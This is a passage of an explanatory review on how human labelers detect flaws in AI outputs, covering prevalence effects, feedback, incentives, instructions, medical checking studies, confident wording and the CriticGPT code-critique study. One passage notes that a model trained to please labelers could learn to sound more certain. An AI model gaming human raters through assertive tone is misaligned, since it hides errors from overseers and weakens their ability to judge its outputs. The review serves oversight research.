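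The average shift may also be overestimated. Smaller studies tended to have bigger shifts, which can happen when small studies with weak results stay unpublished. Caruso and colleagues think real differences between the studies are a likelier cause. They also could not obtain usable data for more than half of the roughly 140 comparisons that met their criteria. Neither problem seems likely to reverse the direction of such a large effect, but both are reasons not to rely on its exact size.

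### When people widen the category instead

Levari, Gilbert and colleagues (2018) found the opposite shift in *Prevalence-induced concept change in human judgment*. They showed people items one at a time and asked whether each belonged to a category. When members of the category became rare, people began to include items they had previously left out.

In the first of seven studies, 21 students judged whether each of 1,000 dots was blue. The dots ranged from very purple to very blue. For some of the students, the share of dots from the blue half of the range fell from 50% to 6%, and these students started to call some purplish dots blue. The same change occurred in later studies even when the researchers warned people that blue dots would become rarer, told them to be consistent, or offered a $10 bonus to the most consistent. When blue dots became more common instead, people called fewer of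 the borderline dots blue.

The last study used text and is the closest to a labeler's job. In it, 84 students acted as an ethics board and read 240 proposals for experiments, typically about 25 words long, approving or rejecting each one. Other people had already rated the proposals as ethical, ambiguous or unethical. For one group, the share of unethical proposals fell from a third to about 4%. That group became more likely to reject ambiguous proposals, while the group with a stable share did not.

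Levari and colleagues did not calculate d' and c, because questions like "Is this proposal acceptable?" have no objectively correct answer. The same is true of judgments of fairness or tone. People's cut-off clearly moved along the rating scale, but the study can't show that the later rejections were wrong.

Feedback may explain much of the conflict between the two lines of research. Levari's participants never learned whether their answers were right. According to Caruso and colleagues, when Lyu and colleagues (2021) repeated this kind of task with and without feedback, people widened the category without feedback and narrowed it with feedback. At low prevalence, people who get feedback on every item repeatedly learn that "no" was correct, while people without feedback notice only that they keep answering "no" and may start to suspect they are overlooking something.

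Other experiments show that feedback works partly by changing what people expect. Schwark and colleagues (2012) falsely told people that some of their correct "absent" answers were misses, and they became readier to report a target. Kunar and colleagues (2025) exaggerated the number of misses in a simulated mammography task and reversed the usual low-prevalence shift. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* reports that, in an earlier series of attempted remedies, only short bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped. The bursts also increased false alarms, as one would expect if they moved the criterion without improving sensitivity.

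### What a labeler with little feedback might do

Labelers who get feedback on only a few items should show a weaker low-prevalence effect than most laboratory volunteers. It is less clear whether the effect would disappear or reverse. In two recent search tasks, one with road hazards and one with cancerous blood cells, taking away feedback eliminated the reluctance to report rare targets but did not make people widen the category. However, a difference of 0.97 is only about half the average shift in the meta-analysis, so the studies without feedback must still have had a substantial shift.

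The kind of flaw probably matters too. Finding a bug in a long program or an invented source among twenty real ones means searching for something definite, and a labeler who rarely finds one may stop looking carefully. Condescension is a matter of degree, like the ethics of Levari's proposals, and a labeler who rarely sees it may start to object to milder cases. The same person could therefore miss more invented sources and become stricter about tone. This is an extrapolation from laboratory tasks, since none of these experiments used AI outputs. *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI* (2026), the closest labeling work, used images of blood cells and found that misses fell and false alarms rose as targets became more common.

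If labelers did widen the category, they could hide a model's improvement. Suppose 20% of outputs are flawed, and labelers flag 84% of those and 5% of the sound ones. They flag about 21% of all outputs. The developer then halves the share of flawed outputs to 10%, but the labelers grow stricter and flag 12% of sound outputs, while still flagging 84% of flawed ones. They now flag about 19% of all outputs, so the model seems to have barely changed.

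### Mind wandering as a rival explanation

People might also miss rare targets because the work is boring. *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering* (Dewis, Hout and colleagues, 2026) analyzed data from 60 people who searched for a T among Ls in 1,420 displays. A T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 of them and in half for the other 33. No one got feedback. After a quarter of the displays, participants reported whether they had been thinking about the search or about something else.

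The people with rare targets missed more of them, so a low-prevalence effect can occur without feedback. People also made more errors when their minds had wandered. When Dewis and colleagues compared statistical models of the misses, the best one included mind wandering but left out prevalence. Its lead was moderate on one measure and too small to be reliable on another, and in a separate analysis they still found a direct effect of prevalence. They concluded that mind wandering explains much but not all of the effect.

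Their data also give a reason to keep the criterion account. Mind wandering and a higher criterion both increase misses, but a higher criterion reduces false alarms, whereas mind wandering increases them.

| Possible cause | Misses | False alarms | Time spent on displays without a target |
|---|---|---|---|
| Higher identification threshold | More | Fewer | No clear prediction |
| Earlier quitting | More | Fewer | Shorter |
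| More mind wandering | More | More | Longer |
| **Low prevalence, as observed by Dewis and colleagues** | More | Fewer | Shorter |

People made more misses and more false alarms when their minds wandered, which in signal detection terms is mainly a loss of sensitivity. But false alarms went down at low prevalence, whereas mind wandering alone should have raised them. The meta-analysis also suggests that rarity does more than make people's minds wander, since it found a large change in the criterion and no reliable change in sensitivity.

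The two explanations can also work together. Someone who has barely looked at a display has little evidence, so they have to rely on what is usual, and when targets are rare that means answering "absent". This would fit Dewis and colleagues' finding that mind wandering increased misses more when targets were rare.

The experiment can show only a limited amount about causes because Dewis and colleagues measured mind wandering by asking people about it and did not control it. The people with rare targets reported clearly more mind wandering only after displays that contained a target. The displays came in random order, so a person's attention beforehand could not depend on whether a target was coming. Some people may have judged how attentive they had been partly from how the search had gone.

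*Target-rate effect in continuous visual search* (Chan and Chan, 2022) found that people missed more targets when targets were rare, with little sign that inattention was the cause. Participants watched a screen of slowly changing items and pressed a key whenever one took on a target feature, such as a particular green. In one experiment, participants also had to detect flashes, as a test of their general alertness, and they were equally alert whether targets were rare or frequent. In another, participants watched for two kinds of target at once and missed more of the rarer kind. General inattention can't easily explain that, because it should affect both kinds.

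### Detection over a long watch

Psychologists studied people watching for rare events long before they studied rare targets in baggage. Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand and report when it occasionally jumped twice its usual distance. People tend to detect fewer signals the longer they do tasks like this, a decline called the vigilance decrement.

If a labeler catches fewer flaws as a shift goes on, sensitivity may have fallen, the criterion may have risen, or both. Fatigue could lower sensitivity. The criterion could rise if a labeler who trained on examples full of flaws gradually learns that real outputs contain few. Comparing false alarms early and late in the shift would help tell these causes apart. According to Caruso and colleagues, early vigilance research by Colquhoun and Baddeley found that the frequency of signals affected only the criterion.

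A labeler's job differs from Mackworth's task because an AI output stays on the screen. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that vigilance experiments use brief signals, while a medical image stays visible until the expert moves on. A labeler whose attention lapses can likewise reread the output, though whether they do may depend on how many outputs they have to finish in an hour.

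### Learning how common flaws are

A labeler has to know the prevalence of flaws to adjust to it. Someone can tell them, or they can learn it from the work, and people seem to use what they learn from experience more than what they are told.

How people gain this experience also matters. In *Base-rate sensitivity through implicit learning* (Wismer and Bohil, 2017), 84 students diagnosed imaginary patients with disease A or B from the height of a bar. Disease A was three times as common, so the best β was 3. Some students learned by making a diagnosis and then seeing the right answer, while others only watched examples labeled with the right answer. By the last test, the first group had an average β of 1.70 and the second group 1.23, where 1 means ignoring the base rate.

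On average, both groups shifted their criterion too little. The students' d' should have been at most about 1. At that value, the best c is about 1.1 from neutral, while a β of 1.70 puts c only about 0.5 from neutral. However, individuals differed widely. For nearly two-thirds of the students who had made diagnoses, a model with the best criterion and some random variation gave the best balance of fit and simplicity on the final test. A distracting memory task straight after each answer did not change β, which suggests that people learn base rates without much deliberate reasoning.

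Labelers in training may learn less about how common flaws are from reading marked examples than from judging the examples and then seeing the answers. The training set would also need a realistic share of flaws, because labelers who practice on a set in which half the examples are flawed may learn to expect the wrong rate.

Expectations from training can persist even after people are correctly told that hazards have become more or less common. In *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue*, Tai, Grange and Honey (2026) had 48 students play firefighters who removed explosive cylinders from a virtual building. Half trained with about six explosive cylinders per building and half with about two. Before the test, the experimenters told them truthfully whether there would now be more, fewer or a similar number. Among students tested with two, those who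 had trained with six removed more harmless cylinders than those who had trained with two, even though they had been told there would be fewer explosive ones.

Each group had only 12 students, and misses were too rare to show much. Caution also made sense, because wrongly removing a cylinder wasted little more than time. Still, a labeler who moves from a poor model to a much better one could make the same mistake and keep flagging at the old rate. Telling people how common targets are does have some influence. Tai and colleagues cite experiments in which people missed more targets after being told that targets would be rare, and the next section describes a dot-comparison task in which researchers stated the odds.

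### Tests on text

Few studies have tested the effect of prevalence on written material. Levari used ethics proposals, and others have used phishing emails, which try to trick people into revealing passwords or other private information. Judgments about phishing emails can be scored as right or wrong. Earlier experiments had found that people miss a larger share of phishing emails when they are rare. Wei's (2023) master's thesis, *An Exploration of the Low Prevalence Effect During Phising Detection*, tried to replicate that finding with real emails and a larger set of them. Each group of participants sorted emails of which 1%, 3%, 5% or 20% were phishing. The groups did not differ significantly in miss rate, criterion or sensitivity.

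This null result is weak evidence against the effect. At 1% prevalence, a person who sorts 300 emails sees only three phishing messages, so one extra miss changes their miss rate by 33 percentage points. All four of Wei's groups had fairly low prevalence, whereas the visual experiments usually compare rare targets with targets that appear half the time. Wei also did not account for differences in English fluency, which could have added noise.

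Reading also differs from looking at a picture in ways that could change the effect. Careful readers go through a text in order, which might prevent some of the incomplete searches seen with cluttered images, but readers who skim could miss even more. A labeler may also read every word of a false statement and still need outside knowledge to notice the problem. Both difficulties occur in code, where a bug can be on a line the labeler skipped or can depend on how several lines interact. None of the experiments described here tested people on code.

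## Do pay and instructions change how readily people flag?

Developers often can't change how common flaws are, but they do control labelers' pay and instructions. In experiments, both pay and instructions shift people's criterion in the intended direction, though usually not as far as the best criterion. Rewards also shift it less than information about the odds does.

### Three times as likely, or three times the points

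In *Type-1 and type-2 decisions feature computational noise of similar magnitude*, Zheng, Xue and colleagues (2026) tested both influences on the same people. Their 319 online participants saw two squares of white dots for 0.3 seconds, one with 100 dots and one with 85, and judged which held more. In some conditions, a cue indicated that one side was three times as likely to be correct. In others, the two sides were equally likely, but a correct answer on one side earned three points instead of one. The cue came either before or after the squares. Participants lost no points for wrong answers, and their points counted towards a cash bonus. They were not told during the task whether their answers were right.

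Either kind of cue makes β equal to 3, so the best criterion lies ln 3 / d' from neutral. The table gives medians for cues that favored the left side.

| Cue | People's criterion | Best criterion | Average drop in d' |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stated odds, before the squares | 0.58 | 0.76 | 0.32 |
| Stated odds, after the squares | 0.75 | 0.95 | 0.19 |
| Unequal points, before the squares | 0.19 | 0.69 | 0.16 |
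| Unequal points, after the squares | 0.30 | 0.73 | 0.11 |

People shifted their criterion in the correct direction with every cue. Including the cues that favored the right side, they moved 70% to 79% of the way to the best criterion when cues stated the odds, but only 28% to 41% of the way when cues concerned points.

People were told that the favored side was three times as likely to be correct as the other side, but it was correct on 66% of trials, which makes it only about twice as likely. So they shifted their criterion too little for the stated odds but slightly too far for the real ones, which would put the best criterion in the first row at about 0.46. They don't seem to have noticed the mismatch, since their criterion was the same in both halves of the experiment. The points were exactly as described, so the shortfall for rewards doesn't have this problem.

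The last column compares d' under these cues with d' under neutral ones. In the standard model, moving the criterion should leave d' unchanged. Zheng and colleagues explain the drop by supposing that people can't hold a shifted criterion steady, and that it varies more the further it is from neutral. If a labeler with a true d' of 2 uses a criterion of 0 on half the outputs and 2 on the other half, their overall hit rate is 50% and their false-alarm rate is 8%, which gives a measured d' of 1.4. A manager who pushes labelers towards a strict or lenient standard may therefore see their measured d' fall even if they can spot flaws just as well as before.

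The gap between how far people adjust for odds and for rewards could matter a great deal for labelers, because rare flaws raise the best criterion and serious misses lower it. In the earlier example with d' = 1, 5% of outputs flawed and misses ten times as bad as false alarms, the best criterion was 0.64. A labeler who moved 75% of the way for the rarity of flaws but 30% of the way for the seriousness of misses would have a criterion of about 1.5 and catch 15% of the flaws instead of 44%. This is only an illustration, since nobody has shown that the 75% and 30% hold for such extreme odds.

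### Why people move too little

One explanation is that people care about being right as well as being paid. Shifting the criterion to suit the odds makes answers more accurate, but shifting it to suit the points makes them less accurate. At a d' of about 1.6, which the third row of the table implies, the best criterion for earning points would lower accuracy from 79% to 74%. It would also earn only about 3% more points than the criterion people used, so they had little reason to shift further.

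Small stakes can't be the whole explanation, however. In *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory*, Kantner, Vettel and Miller (2015) gave students a task in which shifting their criterion too little was expensive. The students studied computer-drawn people and later picked them out from others. The figures looked so alike that d' was only about 0.15. Each correct answer earned 10 cents. In some blocks a miss cost 20 cents and a false alarm cost nothing, and in others the costs were reversed.

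With so little evidence, the best policy when misses were costly was to say "yes" every time, which would have earned 5 cents per figure. Without feedback, the students still missed about 29% of the figures they had studied. At their average error rates, they would have earned only about half of what was available. Penalties shifted their answers no more than telling them that they had studied 70% or 30% of the figures did.

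Kantner and colleagues favor an explanation that Green and Swets had suggested decades earlier, that people don't like to ignore the evidence in front of them, even when it is nearly worthless. An observer who always gives the same answer may feel that they aren't doing the job. Kantner and colleagues tested this by having 91 students do a version of the task with nothing to remember. They told the students that they hadn't seen the suspects because of an equipment failure, and that clothing, skin color and expression were no guide. The students still made the error they were supposed to avoid at least 24% of the time. Some admitted afterwards that they had judged by appearance because they had "nothing else to go on".

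Other explanations apply mainly to base rates. People may underestimate how unequal the odds are, misjudge how the evidence is distributed, or match their answers to the odds. For example, if 70% of outputs are flawed, a labeler with d' = 1 who wants to be as accurate as possible should flag about 83% of all outputs, but one who matches would flag 70%. These explanations may account for part of the shortfall, but not for why students who knew they had no evidence still avoided the obvious answer.

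A person may also be less responsive to rewards. *Reward Sensitivity and Noise Contribute to Negative Affective Bias* (Lütkenherm, Locke and Robinson, 2024) had 148 people classify tilted lines, with a virtual £4 for one direction and £1 for the other. When a line was horizontal and gave no clue, the best strategy was always to choose the £4 answer. People who had responded more strongly to rewards in a separate learning task chose it more often, and people whose responses had been more erratic chose it less often. Both relationships were modest.

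People differ widely in how far they shift their criterion. In 468 tests of stated odds, penalties and instructions, Kantner and colleagues found 22 in which a person's criterion shifted by more than 3.5, close to the maximum, and 46 in which it shifted by less than 0.10. A manager could not tell whether the students who barely shifted had ignored the policy, misunderstood it or decided to trust their own judgment. A developer who changes a policy would need to check each labeler's hits and false alarms, since a change in the team's average could come from only some of its members.

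### Paying more for rare targets

Higher rewards can reduce the low-prevalence effect. In *Graded prioritisation of targets in search*, Hadjipanayi, Ludwig and Kent (2023) had people search for three possible targets, only one of which could appear at a time. When a display contained a target, it was the most common one 70% of the time and the rarest one 10% of the time. One group of 36 people earned seven points for finding the rarest target and one for the most common, which offset the difference in frequency. Another group of 36 earned two points for any target.

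Both groups missed the rarest targets more often than the most common ones. The odds of an error were about 3.6 times as high for the rarest target as for the most common one when the rewards were equal, and about 2.1 times as high when the rarest target earned more points. The researchers decided to compare the groups only after seeing the results. The points were also weak incentives, since they could only be exchanged for entries in a £25 lottery, and participants had to answer within a second to earn them.

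Earlier studies disagree about whether rewards help people detect rare targets. Hadjipanayi and colleagues cite work by Navalpakkam and colleagues in which higher rewards restored detection, and contrary results from Won and Leber and from Clark and Gilchrist. Extra pay might also direct attention to the valuable target, which would improve the search as well as shift the criterion. For a labeler, a larger bonus for finding dangerous drug doses than for finding typing errors might have either effect.

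### Changing only the wording

Instructions can shift the criterion without any change in pay or prevalence. In another of their tasks, Kantner and colleagues asked students to imagine they were on security patrol. In some blocks, a "suspicious" answer meant only questioning and a search, and the instructions stressed not missing anyone. In others, it meant pursuit and probable injury, and the instructions stressed not accusing the innocent. In both types of block, 30% of the figures were suspects.

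Therre, Bell and colleagues (2024) made a similar comparison with police lineups in *On the possible advantages of combining small lineups with instructions*. They showed people a staged attack and then asked them to identify the attackers. Some people read neutral instructions, which mentioned that the culprit might be absent, and others read instructions to choose someone only if they were "very certain". The table gives the results for six-person lineups, where a hit means choosing the culprit and a false alarm means choosing anyone from a lineup without the culprit. The two patrol figures marked "about" are estimates from the average d' and c.

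| Task | Instruction | Hits | False alarms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patrol, no feedback | Don't miss a suspect | 69% | about 64% |
| Patrol, no feedback | Don't accuse the innocent | about 42% | 39% |
| Lineup, one photo at a time | Neutral | 31% | 66% |
| Lineup, one photo at a time | Only if very certain | 25% | 50% |
| Lineup, all photos together | Neutral | 36% | 47% |
| Lineup, all photos together | Only if very certain | 29% | 30% |

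The stricter wording reduced both hits and false alarms in every task, as a higher criterion should. But in the lineups it also included a claim that the culprit was unlikely to be present, when half the lineups contained one, so Therre and colleagues can't separate the effect of asking for certainty from that of lowering people's expectations. In their model, which assumes that people either detect the culprit or guess, the strict wording clearly reduced guessing. It had no reliable effect on detection, although detection fell slightly in both experiments.

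Researchers have disagreed about whether warning eyewitnesses that the culprit might be absent reduces correct identifications as well as false ones. *ROCs in Eyewitness Identification* (Mickes, Seale-Carlisle and colleagues, 2017) describes a 1997 review in which Steblay concluded that the warning reduced only false identifications. Clark reanalyzed the same data in 2005 and found that both fell.

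Mickes and colleagues also tested whether rewording the instructions has the same effect as applying different cut-offs to confidence ratings. Their 5,223 participants watched a video of a theft and then saw a lineup. Some read instructions that ranged from picking the likeliest person even when unsure to picking no one unless 100% certain. Others read a standard instruction and rated their confidence, which let the researchers apply stricter or more lenient cut-offs afterwards. The two methods produced similar but not identical ROC curves. If labelers behave similarly, applying a cut-off to their ratings would have much the same effect as rewriting the guidelines.

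In a word-recognition experiment, *Examining Event-Related Potential (ERP) Correlates of Decision Bias in Recognition Memory Judgments* (Hill and Windmann, 2014) told students to answer "old" either only when they were sure or whenever they had a feeling that they might have seen the word. The instructions shifted the criterion without changing accuracy in the main analysis, but that analysis excluded 8 of the 32 students because they had not become readier to say "old" under the lenient instruction, apparently because some had confused the two conditions. The shift was also smaller when the instruction could change with every word than when it stayed the same for a block of words. Labelers might have similar trouble with guidelines that require certainty about one kind of flaw but only suspicion about another if the two kinds are mixed together.

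Professionals can also respond to instructions. Sterchi, Hättenschwiler and Schwaninger (2019), in *Detection measures for visual inspection of X-ray images of passenger baggage*, had 31 airport screeners inspect 128 images, half of which contained a prohibited item. When the researchers told the screeners to flag more readily, their measured d' fell. The researchers attribute this drop to the assumption, built into d', that both evidence curves have the same width. Prohibited items vary in how hard they are to recognize, which would make their curve wider, and a measure that allowed for this showed no drop. Eye tracking suggested that the instruction changed how screeners decided, not how they searched, so a similar instruction may not help a labeler who stops reading early.

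Feedback can work against an instruction. When Kantner and colleagues told students after each answer whether they had been right, misses rose by about 10 percentage points in the blocks where students were supposed to avoid misses. The students had probably learned that suspects were in the minority. When the researchers raised the share of suspects to half, feedback reduced misses. A developer who asks labelers to avoid misses but gives them feedback on mostly flawless gold items could create the same conflict.

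### Bonuses, penalties and guidelines for labelers

The participants in these experiments judged dots, words, faces and baggage, so we can only infer how far the findings apply to people who check AI outputs. The main research on paying such people concerns a different problem.

*How Humans Help LLMs* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) studies how to pay people who choose the better of two outputs. In its model, an annotator either considers a pair carefully or picks at random. The developer can't see which one the annotator did, and often has no true label to compare the answer with, because people can legitimately prefer different outputs. It can ask experts to recheck some answers, or it can test whether an annotator's answers are consistent.

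Liu and colleagues then compare a fixed bonus for good enough results with pay that rises in proportion to measured quality. Either scheme leaves the developer worse off than if it could observe quality perfectly, but the loss shrinks as it checks more answers. Checking four times as many cuts the loss to about a quarter with proportional pay, but only to slightly less than half with the fixed bonus. They derived these results mathematically and used real preference data to illustrate their analysis, so the results don't show how annotators would respond to either scheme.

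Paying labelers to be careful should mainly affect sensitivity. If labeler A from the earlier examples answered at random on a fifth of the outputs, A's hit rate would fall from 84% to 77% and the false-alarm rate would rise from 16% to 23%. A's d' would drop from 2 to about 1.5, while c would stay at 0. A bonus that stopped the random answers would restore d', but it wouldn't correct a labeler who reads carefully and flags too few outputs. Consistency checks might not detect that labeler either, since someone who passes every output is perfectly consistent.

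A bonus for agreeing with colleagues could worsen a shared reluctance to flag. Suppose the company pays a labeler for matching labeler B, who catches half of the flaws. Even when the labeler is certain that an output is flawed, B will flag it only half the time, so passing it is as likely to earn the bonus as flagging it. When the labeler is less certain, passing is more likely to earn the bonus. This assumes that every flaw is equally hard for B to notice. In practice B would be more likely to flag an obvious one, so a labeler paid this way might still flag obvious flaws but pass subtle ones.

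Bonuses for accuracy have a similar weakness when flaws are rare, because passing nearly everything is then accurate. They would also reward the preference for being right that already seems to keep people from adjusting fully when one kind of error is worse than the other. Penalties for missing gold items do encourage flagging, which helps when misses are serious, but they might have to be very large. If labelers always moved 30% of the way, a developer who wanted them to treat a miss as three times as bad as a false alarm would have to penalize it about 39 times as heavily. That figure extrapolates from one result in a dot task, far beyond the range the researchers tested, and such a penalty could also drive labelers away or lead them to flag everything.

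Changing the guidelines costs less, but a labeler told to "flag anything doubtful" or "flag only if certain" still doesn't know how much doubt is enough. A developer could name a probability, such as 75%, though labelers might not apply it accurately. In another part of their experiment, Zheng and colleagues asked people to report high confidence only when they were at least 75% sure, and kept that definition on the screen. For one of the two answers, the median criterion for high confidence was 0.73, while the best criterion according to the formula was 2.00. People therefore claimed to be at least 75% sure on much weaker evidence than that requires, although their pay did not depend on getting the rating right.

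## How well do people find flaws in AI outputs, alone and with an AI critic?

Most of the experiments so far used dots, x-rays or lineups. To measure how well people check AI outputs, researchers need outputs whose flaws they already know, so they usually plant an error in some outputs, leave others unaltered, and give the mixture to people who don't know which are which. The hit rate is the share of altered outputs that people flag, and the false-alarm rate is the share of unaltered outputs they flag. Many studies count only the hits, which makes it impossible to calculate d' or c.

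*LLM Judges Verify Presence, Not Absence* (Fox, Markham and colleagues, 2026) describes a five-country study in which clinicians reported errors in 6.2% of a set of AI-written medical notes and an automated reviewer reported them in 24.4%. Without planted flaws, it is hard to tell whether the clinicians missed many errors or the reviewer raised many false alarms.

### What makes a planted flaw a fair test

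Planted flaws can differ from the mistakes a model makes by itself. *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs* (McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues, 2024) tested both bugs that contractors had inserted into code and bugs that ChatGPT had produced and a person had already caught. The inserted bugs were more severe on average, but less typical of the model. The natural bugs were easier to find, partly because the set included only bugs that someone had already noticed. A hit rate measured on such a set is therefore likely to be too high.

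The unaltered outputs need checking too. Fox and colleagues compared 98 medical notes written by clinicians with transcripts of the consultations, and found at least one material discrepancy in every note. The averages were about 11 per note in one collection and 7 in the other. A researcher who assumed such a note was sound would record a false alarm when a labeler correctly flagged it. Specialists may not be able to settle whether a flag is correct. In another study that Fox and colleagues cite, ten clinicians agreed only modestly about which of an automated judge's flags were genuine.

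Omissions are especially hard to plant. When Fox and colleagues tried to remove every trace of a fact from a note, 44% of the attempts failed their checks, mostly because the fact still appeared somewhere else or the note no longer read naturally.

A planted test can also change the behavior it is meant to measure. If half of the test items are flawed but only 2% of normal items are, labelers who notice the difference may lower their criterion during the test. The mammography experiment described earlier avoided this by mixing its test cases into the normal workload.

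### Doctors checking AI drafts

Biro and colleagues (2025) planted errors in AI-drafted replies to patients' messages to test whether doctors would catch them. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care doctors from 13 clinics reviewed 18 messages with drafted replies and could edit each reply before "sending" it. Four of the drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them: a misspelled drug name, outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination, a failure to recognize signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply that treated a child's diabetic emergency as a stomach bug.

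For each error, between 13 and 15 of the 20 doctors failed to make an adequate correction, according to epocrates. On average, a doctor missed two-thirds of the four flawed drafts, and only one doctor corrected them all. Afterwards, 90% of the doctors said they trusted the drafts, and 75% said the drafts were safe to use.

Neither PcMED Project nor Medical Economics gives a false-alarm rate, so we can't tell from the hit rate of one-third how well the doctors could distinguish good drafts from bad ones. They may have distinguished them fairly well but rarely objected, or they may have barely been able to distinguish them.

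| Hit rate | False-alarm rate, if it had been | d' | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| 33% | 1% | 1.9 | 1.4 |
| 33% | 20% | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 33% | 33% | 0 | 0.4 |

The doctors in the first row would resemble labeler B, who needs a reason to object more readily. The doctors in the last row would need better evidence, such as the patient's record.

Between 35% and 45% of the doctors sent the flawed drafts unchanged, while at least 65% missed each error. So for each flawed draft, between a fifth and two-fifths of the doctors changed something but left the error in. They had presumably read at least part of the draft, so careless approval probably doesn't explain all of the misses. False alarms would be hard to count in such a task, because a doctor might edit a sound draft to make it warmer rather than to fix a flaw.

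Biro and colleagues suggest that the doctors may have become less vigilant because most drafts were sound. That would fit the low-prevalence effect, since 22% of the drafts were flawed. But every doctor saw the same share of flawed drafts, so the study can't show whether they would have caught more errors if errors had been more common. With only four errors, the average also depends heavily on which errors the researchers chose.

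### Other detection rates from medicine

Fox and colleagues collected the published figures they could find on how often people notice errors and omissions in medical text. They give no separate false-alarm rate for any of these figures.

| Study | Who checked | What they looked for | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biro and colleagues | 20 primary care doctors | Errors and omissions in drafted replies | Caught about a quarter to a third |
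| MEDEC, a set of clinical texts with known errors | 2 physicians | One wrong statement, or none | Judged 81% and 69% of texts correctly |
| Bedi and colleagues (2026) | Clinicians with the source document beside them | Omissions | Caught 50.4% |
| Shen and colleagues (2026) | 12 radiologists | Missing words that a reader could notice from the text alone | Caught 42% to 92%, with an average of 61.8% |

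These rates come from different tasks, so they don't show that radiologists are better checkers than primary care doctors. Noticing that a sentence lacks a word is much easier than noticing that a note leaves out an allergy. Some MEDEC texts had no error, so false alarms lowered the physicians' accuracy. But one accuracy figure isn't enough to calculate both d' and c.

The range among the radiologists could come entirely from differences in their criterion, not their skill. If two readers both had a d' of 2, one who caught 42% of flaws would raise false alarms on about 1% of sound texts, and one who caught 92% would raise them on about 28%. Fox and colleagues call a detection number without a false-alarm rate "uninterpretable".

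Biro's doctors caught omissions about as often as they caught other errors. Fox and colleagues contrast this with AI judges, which were much worse at noticing omissions than false statements. But Fox and colleagues did not test people, and Biro's comparison is based on four drafts.

### Confident wording

An output's tone can affect whether people notice that it is wrong. For *Human Feedback Is Not Gold Standard*, Hosking, Blunsom and Bartolo (2024) had several language models write news summaries, product descriptions and how-to guides. Hidden instructions told the models to sound authoritative and persuasive in some cases, and cautious and uncertain in others. Crowdworkers then marked whether each output contained various kinds of error. The researchers carefully checked 300 examples for each kind of error themselves to estimate the true error rates.

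Crowdworkers reported fewer factual errors than the researchers did, and the gap grew with the confidence of the writing, from about 5 percentage points for cautious outputs to 16 for outputs with no instruction about tone and 22 for assertive ones. The gap also grew for outputs that misrepresented the material in the request. The researchers acknowledge that their own ratings were not strictly unbiased. But comparing the two sets of ratings allows for the possibility that the tone instructions changed how many errors the models made, which comparing the crowdworkers' ratings alone would not.

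The study compared overall error rates and did not count hits and false alarms separately. Suppose that 40% of the assertive outputs were wrong and that crowdworkers flagged 18% of all of them, a gap of 22 points. They could have flagged 42% of the wrong outputs and 2% of the correct ones (a d' of about 1.9), or 30% of the wrong ones and 10% of the correct ones (a d' of about 0.8). So assertive writing might make wrong answers harder to tell from correct ones, or it might make every answer look better.

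The study also gives a hint about false alarms. Hosking and colleagues sometimes showed crowdworkers an output that answered a different request. Such an output should be no more likely to contain a false statement than any other output from the same model, and the instructions said to judge facts regardless of the request. Crowdworkers still marked these outputs as factually wrong more often. People seem to form a general impression of an answer and then find specific errors more or less readily to match it. A confident tone could improve that impression and so make people find errors less readily.

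A researcher could test this directly by writing the same true and false statements in both tones and counting the flags on each. This matters more because people also prefer assertive answers. In Hosking's data, ratings of assertiveness and overall quality correlated at 0.68, so a model trained to please labelers could learn to sound more certain.

### A training session that raised sensitivity

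Kamali, Gerstner and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI Literacy Training Improves Intelligence Analysts' Discrimination*, did count false alarms. Participants had to tell AI-made images from photographs, so the "signal" was that an image was AI-made, not that it was flawed. An AI-made image may be good for its purpose. Still, the study shows what researchers can learn about an intervention by measuring both misses and false alarms.

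The participants were 32 US government intelligence analysts. Each judged 40 images, attended a 30-minute training session, and then judged 40 more. About half of the images were real. The training covered signs of AI generation such as malformed hands, waxy skin, garbled lettering and inconsistent shadows, and warned against relying too much on any one of them. Two groups saw the two sets of images in opposite orders, so that a difference in difficulty between the sets would not look like an effect of training.

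After the session, the analysts were better at telling the two kinds of image apart (d' rose by 0.36, p = 0.003). Their criterion moved by 0.12 towards calling images AI-made, but this could be chance (p = 0.230). With only 32 people, a criterion shift of as much as 0.3 would still be compatible with the data.

It is less clear which errors the training reduced, but most of the gain seems to have come from people catching more AI-made images. Averaging the two groups' results from Kamali and colleagues' regression shows that hits rose from about 78% to 86% and false alarms fell from about 36% to 33%. These averages fit the reported changes in d' and c, so the main conclusion still holds. Kamali and colleagues report a larger change in accuracy on real images, a rise of 14 percentage points, and say that this drove the improvement. But the regression term behind that figure mostly measures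 how much the two halves of the image set differed in difficulty, because each group saw a different half first.

Other training has worked less well. Kamali and colleagues describe an earlier study in which training raised people's accuracy on AI-made portraits by nearly 20 points but lowered it on real ones by 5. Testing people only on AI-made portraits would have missed that drop. They also cite Bray and colleagues (2023), who found no significant improvement from written checklists without examples or feedback. If the same is true of labelers, adding a list of common flaws to the guidelines may help less than showing them examples.

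### CriticGPT

Another way to help labelers is to show them criticism from a second AI model. OpenAI's *AI-written critiques help humans notice flaws* (2022) reports that people found flaws in summaries much more often when they could read a model's critiques. This higher hit rate could come from either higher sensitivity or a lower criterion.

Two years later, McAleese and colleagues at OpenAI applied the idea to code. They trained CriticGPT, a model based on GPT-4, to point out problems in code that ChatGPT had written. Both models are now old, but the study remains a detailed comparison of people working alone, the critic alone, and the two together.

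Contractors made the test items by inserting a subtle bug into ChatGPT's code and writing an explanation of it, as if they had found it in a review. The researchers asked them to check that an AI critic missed the bug in at least one of three attempts, but did not strictly enforce this. Other contractors then reviewed the altered code. They had a median of five years' experience with Python, could run the code and consult manuals, and spent a median of about 50 minutes on each review. Contractors who didn't know who had written each review then judged whether it mentioned the planted bug.

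CriticGPT caught substantially more of the planted bugs than the human reviewers did, and so did ordinary ChatGPT when asked for a critique. McAleese and colleagues give three main reasons, in order of importance: the human reviewers wrote fewer comments, they sometimes lacked knowledge of a particular software library, and some of the bugs were hard to spot.

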